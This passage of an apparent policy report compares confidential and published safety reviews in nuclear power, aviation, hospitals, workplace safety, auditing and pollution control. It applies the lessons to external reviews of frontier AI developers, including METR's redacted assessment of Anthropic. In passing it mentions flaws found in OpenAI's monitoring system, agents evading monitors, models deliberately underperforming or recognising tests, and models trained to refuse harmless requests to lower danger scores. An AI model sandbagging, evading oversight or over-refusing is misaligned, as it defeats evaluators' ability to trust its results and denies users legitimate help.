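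The campaigners objected that the NRC could have compelled the plants to hand over the reports. They alleged that it had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO took on a voluntary system instead. The majority replied that the law does not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, argued in dissent that companies could now make information confidential by withholding it for long enough to establish a custom. She was right that nobody would then judge whether the custom was reasonable.

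In 2019 the Supreme Court adopted a similarly broad definition of confidential information for disclosures companies must make. A developer that gives CAISI, the American government's testing centre, an internal safety report in confidence could therefore probably keep it from the public. A legislature that wants such reports published would have to require it by law.

### What both systems missed at Davis-Besse

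In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid was more than six inches thick, but at that spot only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressurised cooling water. The corrosion had continued for years even though NRC inspectors worked at the plant full-time and INPO's teams visited it.

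The NRC had come close to finding the hole a few months earlier. Its staff suspected cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, and in late 2001 they drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected. The NRC had successfully used its power to close a plant at Peach Bottom, but here it hesitated and let the reactor run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had decided this largely to spare the company money.

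After Davis-Besse, outsiders could judge the NRC's performance much more easily than INPO's. The inspector general published the account of the NRC's decision, and Congress could question the agency about it. INPO's earlier evaluations of the plant stayed confidential, so outsiders could not establish in the same detail whether its teams had overlooked the acid deposits or had seen them and failed to persuade the company. INPO did send the technical lessons to its members, so its secrecy did little to stop other plants from learning about the corrosion. The case gives no reason to think that published inspections find more problems than confidential ones.

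### The warning before TWA 514

The main confidential reporting system in aviation also followed a disaster. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for their approach, and they took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet. The captain noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby route, but decided this limit did not apply to him.

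About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). United had recently started a programme that let pilots report hazards anonymously and without punishment. The crew used it, and United sent all its pilots a notice reminding them to check the minimum altitudes before descending, but TWA's pilots did not get it.

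According to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a United representative did contact the Dulles tower, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran, about the problem. He understood that controllers would in future clear flights for this approach about 30 nautical miles from the airport and would normally monitor them on radar. The controller cleared Flight 514 at 44 miles, so this informal understanding with one tower had evidently changed little. United had also asked several of its other pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so United saw no need to make a formal recommendation to the FAA.

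The US Air Force and TWA had both already warned the FAA that pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed the agency's failure to act over several years as a contributing factor in the crash. United's notice might well have saved the flight if TWA's pilots had received it, but better reporting would not have been enough by itself, because the FAA had not acted on the warnings it did receive.

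### A neutral holder for pilots' reports

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept hazards to themselves because they feared punishment. About five months after the crash, the FAA invited them to send it reports, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Pilots who did so were reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In August 1975 the FAA therefore agreed to let NASA run the programme, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened the following April. The FAA funds it and grants the immunity, while NASA, which cannot discipline pilots, sets its policy and analyses the reports.

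Under this immunity, a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can avoid the penalty, although the FAA may still find that a violation occurred. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. This makes reporting an honest mistake much safer than hiding it, while the FAA can still punish serious misconduct.

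By the 20th anniversary of its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1996, NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports and, by its own account, had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. It had issued more than 2,500 alerts, or about one for every 135 reports. NASA says the system has saved lives, which is very plausible but hard to measure because nobody can count prevented crashes. The reports give an uneven picture of aviation. In March 1996, airline pilots submitted 71 per cent of reports and controllers only 3 per cent, so NASA heard about air traffic control mostly from pilots.

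NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports, then adds them to a database that anyone can search. In most AI reviews, readers know which company the evaluators examined but may not see the evidence. Those reviews also offer little protection to worried employees. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before listening to the concerns of an employee who is not on the approved list.

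### Published findings and protected testimony

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains these rules. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built, registered or operated it may send representatives. The inquiry's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

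Annex 13 protects witness statements and cockpit voice recordings from disclosure for purposes other than accident investigation, unless the competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future investigations. The country leading the investigation must publish the final report, if possible within 12 months. A pilot can therefore speak fairly freely to investigators, and the public still learns what caused the crash. However, investigators may include what a witness said in the report if it is relevant to their analysis.

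The rules also limit how far interested parties can shape the report. The other countries taking part in the investigation usually have 60 days to comment on a draft. The investigators must either amend the text to reflect a comment or, if the country that sent it wishes, append the comment to the report. If METR had appended OpenAI's objections to its report on the Hugging Face attack, readers could have judged the objections themselves.

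Annex 13 depends on governments to follow it, and they do not always. Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crash in December 2022, almost four years after the accident. The NTSB complained that the report did not include its comments in full, so it published them itself. This remedy worked because the NTSB is a public body that did not need permission to publish.

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

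The Ethiopian aircraft was the second 737 MAX to crash within five months, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it delegates much of its certification work to manufacturer employees it authorises to act on its behalf.

In 2020 the House Transportation Committee published an investigation of how the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX had gone wrong. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not hear of it. These employees were supposed to represent the public, but Boeing controlled their pay and careers. In a 2016 survey of them, 39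 per cent of those who answered reported undue pressure.

The FAA also failed to act on its own information. After the first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, it estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate only when Congress released it more than a year later. American pilots meanwhile sent ASRS several complaints about the MAX, including one that called its manual seriously inadequate. Most of these probably did not concern MCAS. The FAA was not obliged to respond to the complaints, which journalists found in the public database after the second crash.

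The Boeing 737 MAX case was mainly a failure of independence, and secrecy made it worse. It is the closest precedent for a law that leaves inspection to private experts. The outside verifiers in the proposed FRONTIER Act would clearly improve on Boeing's arrangement, even though developers would still pay them. But a federal office without engineers who could challenge a verifier's report would be little better informed than the FAA was about MCAS.

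### The regulator and the neutral holder in AI

Frontier AI only partly meets the conditions under which confidentiality worked in these industries. In Europe, it has a strong regulator, the Commission. In the United States, developers face a threat of government intervention that is real but hard to predict. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the White House publicly resists "an FDA for AI", yet fears about hacking forced it to improvise regulation twice in one summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. INPO could warn a chief executive that the NRC had the power to close his plant and had used it, but an AI evaluator can't point to a similarly established procedure.

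AI has no equivalent of NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots. CAISI cannot punish developers, just as NASA cannot punish pilots. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose export ban led Anthropic to suspend two models in June. An engineer could reasonably fear that her report would reach officials who could act against her employer. California's Office of Emergency Services may also pass incident reports to other authorities. METR comes closest to NASA's role, but it needs developers' consent to publish what they tell it and cannot grant immunity.

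A research agency outside the Commerce Department could take confidential reports directly from AI company staff. It would need a law protecting people who report in good faith, including those who have signed an NDA. The agency would have to adapt NASA's rules somewhat, because only a few companies train frontier models and an expert could often identify the company from the technical details even if the engineer's name were removed. The agency might have to hold some reports back until it had several similar ones, or publish the hazard without describing the model.

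### Shared lessons and a common fate

AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members. All the major frontier developers except xAI belong to it, according to Lawfare, but it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and conclude that voluntary initiatives can be useful in AI if they use the companies' own expertise.

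INPO's event reports would be the easiest part of its system to copy. The Forum could circulate technical accounts of flaws that a developer had already fixed, such as those METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. Companies may worry about competition law, as Trout notes, but the government could clarify that they are allowed to share safety information.

It is less certain that AI companies share a common fate. Trout argues that they do, since an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could turn the public against all of them. Each company still has a reason to cut corners, because it keeps the benefits of a faster release while its rivals bear much of the damage if something goes wrong. Even if every company means well, when several judge separately whether a model is safe, the most optimistic one may release it by mistake. This becomes more likely as the number of companies grows, so they need to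 share what they know before any of them acts.

Competition weakens the comparison between nuclear utilities and AI companies. The utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate regions and competed for few customers, so a chief executive lost little by explaining how his plant had solved a problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers, and a rival's accident may bring them business. RAND, a research organisation, compared seven American security regimes for lessons on AI and likewise questioned whether self-regulation is adequate under competitive pressure.

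The nuclear companies had a common fate, but they did not cooperate until an accident forced them to. From 1975, American law required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. According to Trout, the operators created no effective body to police each other until Three Mile Island. A common fate can also encourage companies to stay silent. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Fear for the industry's reputation had led the companies to inspect each other, and it also led them to keep evidence from the public.

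Even INPO may find it hard to keep the whole industry in its membership. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups have been reluctant to join, although TerraPower, which is developing a new type of reactor, has joined. AI would have this problem from the beginning, because xAI stays out of the Forum and new developers appear much faster than new nuclear companies.

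Trout's remedy is to require the leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophe, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. The insurer could then raise a developer's premiums after a bad confidential review, or refuse to cover it, which could leave the developer unable to operate legally. Most of the other proposals would place a public authority over the private reviewers. Lawfare suggests a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under rules the government approves. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

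These public bodies would address the failure at Peach Bottom more directly than an insurer would, because reviewers could go to them when a company ignored the reviewers' advice. They would help less in cases like Davis-Besse or the 737 MAX, where the regulator already had the power to act and publication helped outsiders learn why it had not. An AI regulator that receives confidential findings should therefore have to publish, after a fixed delay, what it did about them.

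## Experiments on publishing results and paying auditors

Nuclear plants and airlines operate under confidential review and public regulation at the same time, so their history cannot show how much each contributes to safety. Researchers in other fields have come closer to separating the effects of the two. Several compared organisations whose results became public with similar ones whose results did not. An experiment in India, which did not involve publication, changed who chose and paid the auditors.

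### Hospitals with public and private reports

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative through which employers around Madison, Wisconsin, buy health care, published a report on 24 local hospitals. The report compared each hospital's deaths and complications with the number expected given how ill its patients were, and listed the best hospitals first. The Alliance put the report in the Madison newspaper, and employers sent copies to their workers' homes.

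Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared the hospitals in this report with Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals, which they randomly assigned to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. In May 2002 they asked the 115 hospitals with adequate data what they were doing to improve. Out of seven possible improvement activities in obstetrics, the hospitals in the public report averaged 3.4, those with a private report 2.5, and those with no report 2.0.

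The gap was much wider among hospitals with poor obstetric scores, which were attributed largely to heavy bleeding after delivery. In the public group, 88 per cent of these hospitals were working to reduce such bleeding, against 27 per cent in the private group and 9 per cent in the group with no report. The private group knew as much about its own obstetric results as the public group, so a lack of knowledge about them does not explain why it did less.

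However, the researchers did not choose the public group at random. All 24 hospitals in it dealt with the Alliance, whose earlier campaigns on quality may have made the hospitals more ready to respond. The hospitals also described their own efforts, and a hospital whose poor results had just appeared in the local newspaper had a reason to list as many projects as it could.

Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, addressed the problem of self-reporting by tracking patient outcomes over the next two years. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that started with worse-than-expected obstetric scores, only one still had such a score. In the private group, two-thirds of the hospitals that started with poor scores still had them, as did almost as large a share of those with no report.

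These numbers are small, and the result changed when the researchers adjusted for hospital size and for differences in how much the scores varied. The public and private groups then improved by about the same amount on average, and both did better than the hospitals with no report. This was mainly because the rating of one large regional hospital in the public group fell. Without that hospital, the public group was ahead again, but it is hard to justify leaving out a hospital because it doesn't fit the pattern. There is fairly good evidence that publication helped the weakest hospitals, but only weak evidence that it helped hospitals in general more than private feedback did.

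Publication seems to have worked by affecting hospitals' reputations. Hospitals with poor scores expected the report to damage their public image but not to drive patients away, and Hibbard and colleagues found no shift away from them in 2,234 hospital stays. Two years later, only 10 per cent of people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital, though almost half had talked about it. Most local doctors practised at a single hospital, so changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors too. An AI developer's customers can often switch more easily, so a bad public report might lose it customers as well as damage its reputation.

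Publication also made the hospitals more defensive. Staff at hospitals in the public report doubted the validity of its data more than staff at the other hospitals did, and those at the lowest-scoring hospitals doubted it most. AI developers with poor results will probably object to the methods too, and some of their objections will be justified.

Other research on hospitals points the same way. According to The Hospitalist, nearly a dozen studies have found fairly consistently that public reporting leads hospitals to try to improve. But it is easier to get hospitals to try than to get better results, and a hospital can also improve its published figures without improving care.

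### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that do not appear in the data, so they can improve their published death rates by turning away patients who are sicker than the data indicate.

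Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used records from 1987 to 1994 on nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients and almost a million bypass patients, all elderly Americans insured by Medicare, the federal health programme. They compared how trends changed in New York and Pennsylvania after publication with trends in the other states. They judged how ill patients had been before treatment by the cost and length of their hospital stays in the previous year.

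After publication, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7 to 5.3 per cent healthier relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Hospitals have little opportunity to choose which heart attack patients they admit, because a heart attack is an emergency, whereas most bypass operations are planned. The most likely explanation is that surgeons became more selective. In an earlier survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said that published results had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

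The change harmed the sickest patients. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before became about two percentage points more likely to return with heart failure, compared with an average of about 9 per cent for all patients. They also had more repeat heart attacks. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them. Hospital spending also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours.

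A reader of the published figures would have seen outcomes improve instead. Dranove and colleagues repeated their analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, and found that the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this to the healthier mix of patients, not to better surgery.

One benefit of publication was that the sickest heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. The study covers at most four years of publication. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might have given up the operation and others might have become better at it. The study attributes the harm more to the design of these reports than to publication itself. It suggests reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had a particular operation, because surgeons would then gain less by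 refusing to operate.

### Press releases about workplace violations

The Wisconsin researchers and Dranove's team studied how organisations react to publicity about themselves, while Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied how publicity about one company affects others. In May 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce the rule, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below the cutoff.

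A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger fine. Johnson could therefore compare what happened near workplaces on either side of the limit. The draft paper *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) used fines within $10,000 of the limit and followed later inspections for up to three years. To measure compliance, it mostly used OSHA's planned inspections, because a press release might change how many workers complain or have accidents.

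*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's fine, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Injuries fell too. Surprisingly, the drop in violations was larger than the 48 per cent reduction that an ordinary inspection produces at the inspected workplace. OSHA did not strictly follow its rule of publicising fines above a set limit. In the paper's draft, crossing the limit raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, which makes the size of the effect harder to estimate precisely.

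Johnson concluded that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did, up from 40 or more in the 2017 draft. Much of the increase probably comes from counting more distant workplaces, since his later slides, Johnson (2022), *Regulation by Shaming*, show improvements as far as 50 kilometres away. It is more certain that press releases improve compliance than how many inspections each one is worth.

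Publicity improved workplaces in areas where unions were strong but not where they were weak, according to the American Economic Association. Johnson argues that workers who read about dangers at a similar company can press their own employer for changes, and that a union makes this pressure harder to ignore. Local newspapers also increased the effect. Most AI researchers are not in unions, but they are hard to replace, so they may have similar influence over their employers. Nobody has measured whether they use it when a report criticises a developer.

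### Secrecy that ends if the firm does nothing

Publication can put pressure on a company even when it is delayed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, conditionally keeps its most general criticisms secret. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

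The PCAOB publishes the part of each inspection report that describes faults in particular audits, without naming the clients. It withholds its criticisms of the audit firm's quality controls, such as poor training or weak supervision by partners, and gives the firm twelve months to fix the problems. If the board is satisfied, those criticisms stay secret permanently. Otherwise the board publishes them, though the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, to review that decision.

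Conditional secrecy gives a firm a reason to fix its faults even if it cares only about appearances. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' grades, by contrast, stay private even when a plant ignores them. Conditional secrecy also lets an inspector describe a problem frankly without damaging a firm that is willing to correct it.

The best evidence on how publication affects a firm is Nagy (2014), *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, which found that smaller audit firms lost significant market share after the board published criticisms they had failed to remedy. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, had found that clients hardly reacted to the parts of the reports that the board always publishes. The withheld criticisms therefore seem to contain information that clients want, and a firm has good reason to fear their release.

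Nagy's result does not show how many firms improved because of the threat. A firm that ignores its inspector for a year may be badly run in other ways and might have lost clients anyway. To measure the threat's effect, researchers would need to compare firms that face it with similar firms that do not, but the law applies the same rule to every firm. Researchers also see mainly the failures, because the criticisms of a firm that satisfies the board stay secret.

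The twelve months can also become much longer in practice. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had issued in May 2008, the first time it had published such criticisms of one of the four largest audit firms. Clients who relied on Deloitte in the meantime did not know that the board had found faults in the firm's quality controls, or that the firm had not fixed them satisfactorily.

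### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All these forms of publicity depend on the reviewer telling the truth. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditors reported to the state's pollution regulator, but the plants ordinarily chose and paid them, so a strict auditor could expect to lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

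Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing convenient numbers rather than measuring badly.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which is good evidence that the incentives caused the false reports.

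The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so nobody can say how much random assignment, the pooled fee and the repeat measurements each contributed to the improvement. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get much less. The experiment also took place in one state, where the regulator could close plants. Accurate reports might have changed little if nobody had been able to act on them.

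### Applying the results to AI reviews

The Gujarat experiment suggests that AI reviewers' incentives deserve attention before the question of publication. If the state had published its ordinary audits, the public would have read that 7 per cent of plants broke the particulate limit. Publishing a biased review more widely mainly gives more people false reassurance. The experiment also shows that reviews can improve a great deal even when only a regulator sees the reports, so a developer's need for confidentiality does not justify letting it choose its own reviewer.

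Refusing a fee, as Transluce does at OpenAI, is only part of the remedy, because the Gujarat experiment also stopped plants from choosing their auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Leading AI companies would each contribute, for example, 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period. The proposal follows the Gujarat arrangement closely on selection and payment. It mentions having a second person check the work, but the fund should also pay another organisation to repeat a random sample of each assessor's tests. That organisation could sign the same NDA as the assessor.

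Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can examine a frontier model and each has its own speciality, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke. Apollo and Goodfire, for example, could not simply swap tasks. The fund could still choose at random from two or three qualified candidates for each type of review, which would at least stop the developer from picking the most agreeable one.

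METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system but did not verify the repairs, so conditional secrecy would suit this case. Under a rule like the PCAOB's, the reviewers would check the repairs after a deadline, and the public would learn of any serious flaw that remained. The deadline would have to be much shorter than a year because models change quickly. Publication would also be riskier than it is for the PCAOB, because describing an unrepaired flaw in an AI monitor could help an attacker or an agent evade it. The reviewers could instead name the safeguard that still has a serious weakness, without explaining how to exploit it.

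An AI developer judged by published scores could submit its safest model and keep a riskier one for internal use, much as a surgeon judged by the bypass reports could turn away a high-risk patient. It could also train a model to refuse ordinary biology questions, which would lower the model's danger score but make it less useful to medical researchers. To limit such behaviour, reviews should cover every model above a set level of capability, including internal ones, and the developer should not decide which models qualify. Reviews should also report how often each model refuses harmless requests.

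Johnson's figure of 210 inspections has no useful equivalent in AI. A single OSHA press release had such a large effect because many similar workplaces were nearby, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most of them already watch each other closely. The small number of developers would also make an experiment like Wisconsin's very hard to interpret. One large hospital was enough to remove the average difference between public and private reports there, and any leading AI developer could distort the result in the same way.

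The speed of AI development also makes the effect of a review hard to measure. The Wisconsin researchers could return after two years and find the same hospitals delivering babies in much the same way, but an AI developer will probably have replaced every model in the original review by then. If its next model behaves better, the cause may be the review, a new training method or the model having learned to recognise the test.

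The measure of success in these studies is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Each study depended on a count or reading that outsiders could compare between organisations, and the nearest equivalents in AI are much weaker.

| Study | Measure | Nearest equivalent in AI | Why it is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard and colleagues | Complications in childbirth, adjusted for how ill patients were | Misbehaviour per thousand tasks | Outsiders rarely know how many tasks the agents performed or how hard they were |
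| Dranove and colleagues | Readmissions and deaths among all heart attack patients | Harmful incidents across all of a developer's models | Developers do not disclose every incident or internal model |
| Johnson | Violations of written safety rules | Breaches of a developer's safety framework | Each developer writes its own framework |
| Duflo and colleagues | Concentration of a pollutant | Score on a test of dangerous skills | Results depend on the evaluator's method, and a model may underperform deliberately |

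Researchers could still run useful experiments on the reviews themselves, where samples are larger because one review may produce dozens of findings. A developer could agree to let the reviewers re-test a random half of its repairs after one month and the rest after six. The developer would need to know in advance which repairs the reviewers would check early. A separate team could then test all the repairs after one month, and the researchers could compare how many worked in each half. This experiment would need only one willing developer, and nobody would have to publish an unrepaired flaw.

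## How far the public can rely on a redacted report

The hospital and surgeon studies examined results that the public could read in full. Public reports on frontier AI reviews are usually redacted, so readers have to judge what the missing parts probably contained. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more than its customers and chooses what to reveal.

### What silence means

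In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers should read a seller's silence as bad news. The result assumes that the seller can prove its product's quality at no cost, that it can stay silent but can't lie, and that buyers know it has the information.

Suppose an outside reviewer gives each of ten developers a different safety score from 1 to 10. If none of them publishes its score, customers assume the average, 5.5, so developers with a 6 or more benefit from publishing. Once they publish, the remaining scores are 1 to 5. Customers then assume a 3, and the developers with a 4 or a 5 publish too. This continues until only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and customers can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably for AI, nobody would need to require developers to publish.

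Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why outsiders often can't treat a company's silence as a sign of bad news. They may not know whether the company has any news to reveal, so one with a bad result can pass for one that has never had a review. Redactions create a similar doubt, since a blacked-out paragraph may hide either a failed safeguard or a training method that rivals would like to copy.

METR disclosed that the contract for its Frontier Risk Report let participants leave unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers therefore know which four developers stayed to the end, but not whether another left after seeing where the review was heading. If METR had named the participants at the start, a departure would have looked like bad news, but some developers might have declined to join on those terms.

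### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 300 have a serious fault. Reviewers detect 80 per cent of these faults and never report one that isn't there, so they find 240, miss 60, and correctly report nothing on the other 700 models.

If the developers suppress nothing, 760 reports contain no adverse finding: 700 on sound models and 60 on models whose faults the reviewers missed. A reader of one of these reports should put the chance of a serious fault at 60 in 760, or 7.9 per cent, down from 30 per cent before the review.

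If developers silently remove half of the adverse findings, another 120 faulty models appear to have passed. That makes 180 faulty models among 880 clean-looking reports, or 20.5 per cent. If developers remove every adverse finding, all 1,000 reports look clean, and the chance that a model with a clean-looking report is faulty returns to 30 per cent. Readers then learn nothing from the reports, even though the reviewers' work was just as good as in the other cases.

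Suppose instead that developers must announce any redaction in a report. They still redact 120 adverse findings, half of the total. They also redact 20 per cent of the 760 reports without an adverse finding, for innocent reasons such as trade secrets. That adds 152 redacted reports, 12 of them on models with a fault that the reviewers missed. In total, 132 of the 272 redacted reports, or 48.5 per cent, concern faulty models. Of the 608 unredacted reports without an adverse finding, 48 concern faulty models, which is again 7.9 per cent.

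| What the reader sees | Reports | Models with a serious fault | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report, nothing suppressed | 760 | 60 | 7.9% |
| Clean report, half of adverse findings silently removed | 880 | 180 | 20.5% |
| Clean report, all adverse findings silently removed | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Clean report without redactions, where reports must announce them | 608 | 48 | 7.9% |
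| Report with an announced redaction and no visible adverse finding | 272 | 132 | 48.5% |

Announcing redactions lets readers sort the 880 reports that show no fault into 608 that they can trust as much as a full report and 272 that should worry them more than no review at all. It doesn't reveal any hidden finding, and 180 of the 880 models have a fault either way. An insurer that refuses any model with more than a 15 per cent chance of a serious fault would have to turn away all 880 if redactions were silent, but could cover 608 if redactions had to be announced. Developers with innocent reasons for redacting would also have an incentive to redact less, because each redaction would make their model look worse.

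This benefit shrinks when innocent redactions are common. If developers redacted 80 per cent instead of 20 per cent of the reports without an adverse finding, the chance that a redaction hid a fault would be only 23.1 per cent, hardly more than under silent removal. A contract that lets a developer remove any non-public information makes innocent redactions more common, because nearly every report will then contain a redaction.

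Reviewers can restore much of the benefit by saying whether a redaction matters. In the example, if they could say which 120 redactions hid a serious fault, readers would know that those models were faulty and could put the chance of a serious fault in each of the other 760 at 7.9 per cent. METR's reports include a statement of this kind. In the Frontier Risk Report, however, METR described its choice of which redactions to flag as subjective, and the report left out some interesting supporting details without a note.

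Nobody knows the real rates for frontier AI, so readers shouldn't apply these percentages to an actual model. The example still shows that an announced redaction is most useful when redactions are rare and the reviewer is allowed to explain their importance.

### When the evidence disappears but the conclusion stays

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, raises a different difficulty. From 12 August to 29 October, METR worked with internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI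 use, also with great uncertainty.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The worrying conclusion was also public, so this was very different from the silent removal in the example. But readers can't judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Another team might have reached a noticeably different number from the same data. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

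Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The risk of helping other developers is a good reason to hide the causes but a weaker one to hide the size of the speed-up. METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates.

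The finding that Anthropic is moving twice as fast may alarm a safety researcher but delight an investor. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted that Anthropic planned to offer its shares to the public later that month. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the figure is therefore weaker evidence of openness to criticism than it appears.

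METR also made a plainly unwelcome finding about Anthropic's August risk report. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could tell the public this only because it had read the private version too.

Outsiders will eventually be able to check part of the main estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included. Once Anthropic releases those models, other researchers can test them and recalculate the pace, though the tests won't show how much of it came from AI.

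### Who pays the evaluators

Until such checks are possible, the value of a redacted report depends on the reviewers who saw the full evidence. If they leave out half of the serious faults they find, the figure for readers returns to 20.5 per cent. A rule requiring developers to announce redactions won't help in that case, because the developer has redacted nothing.

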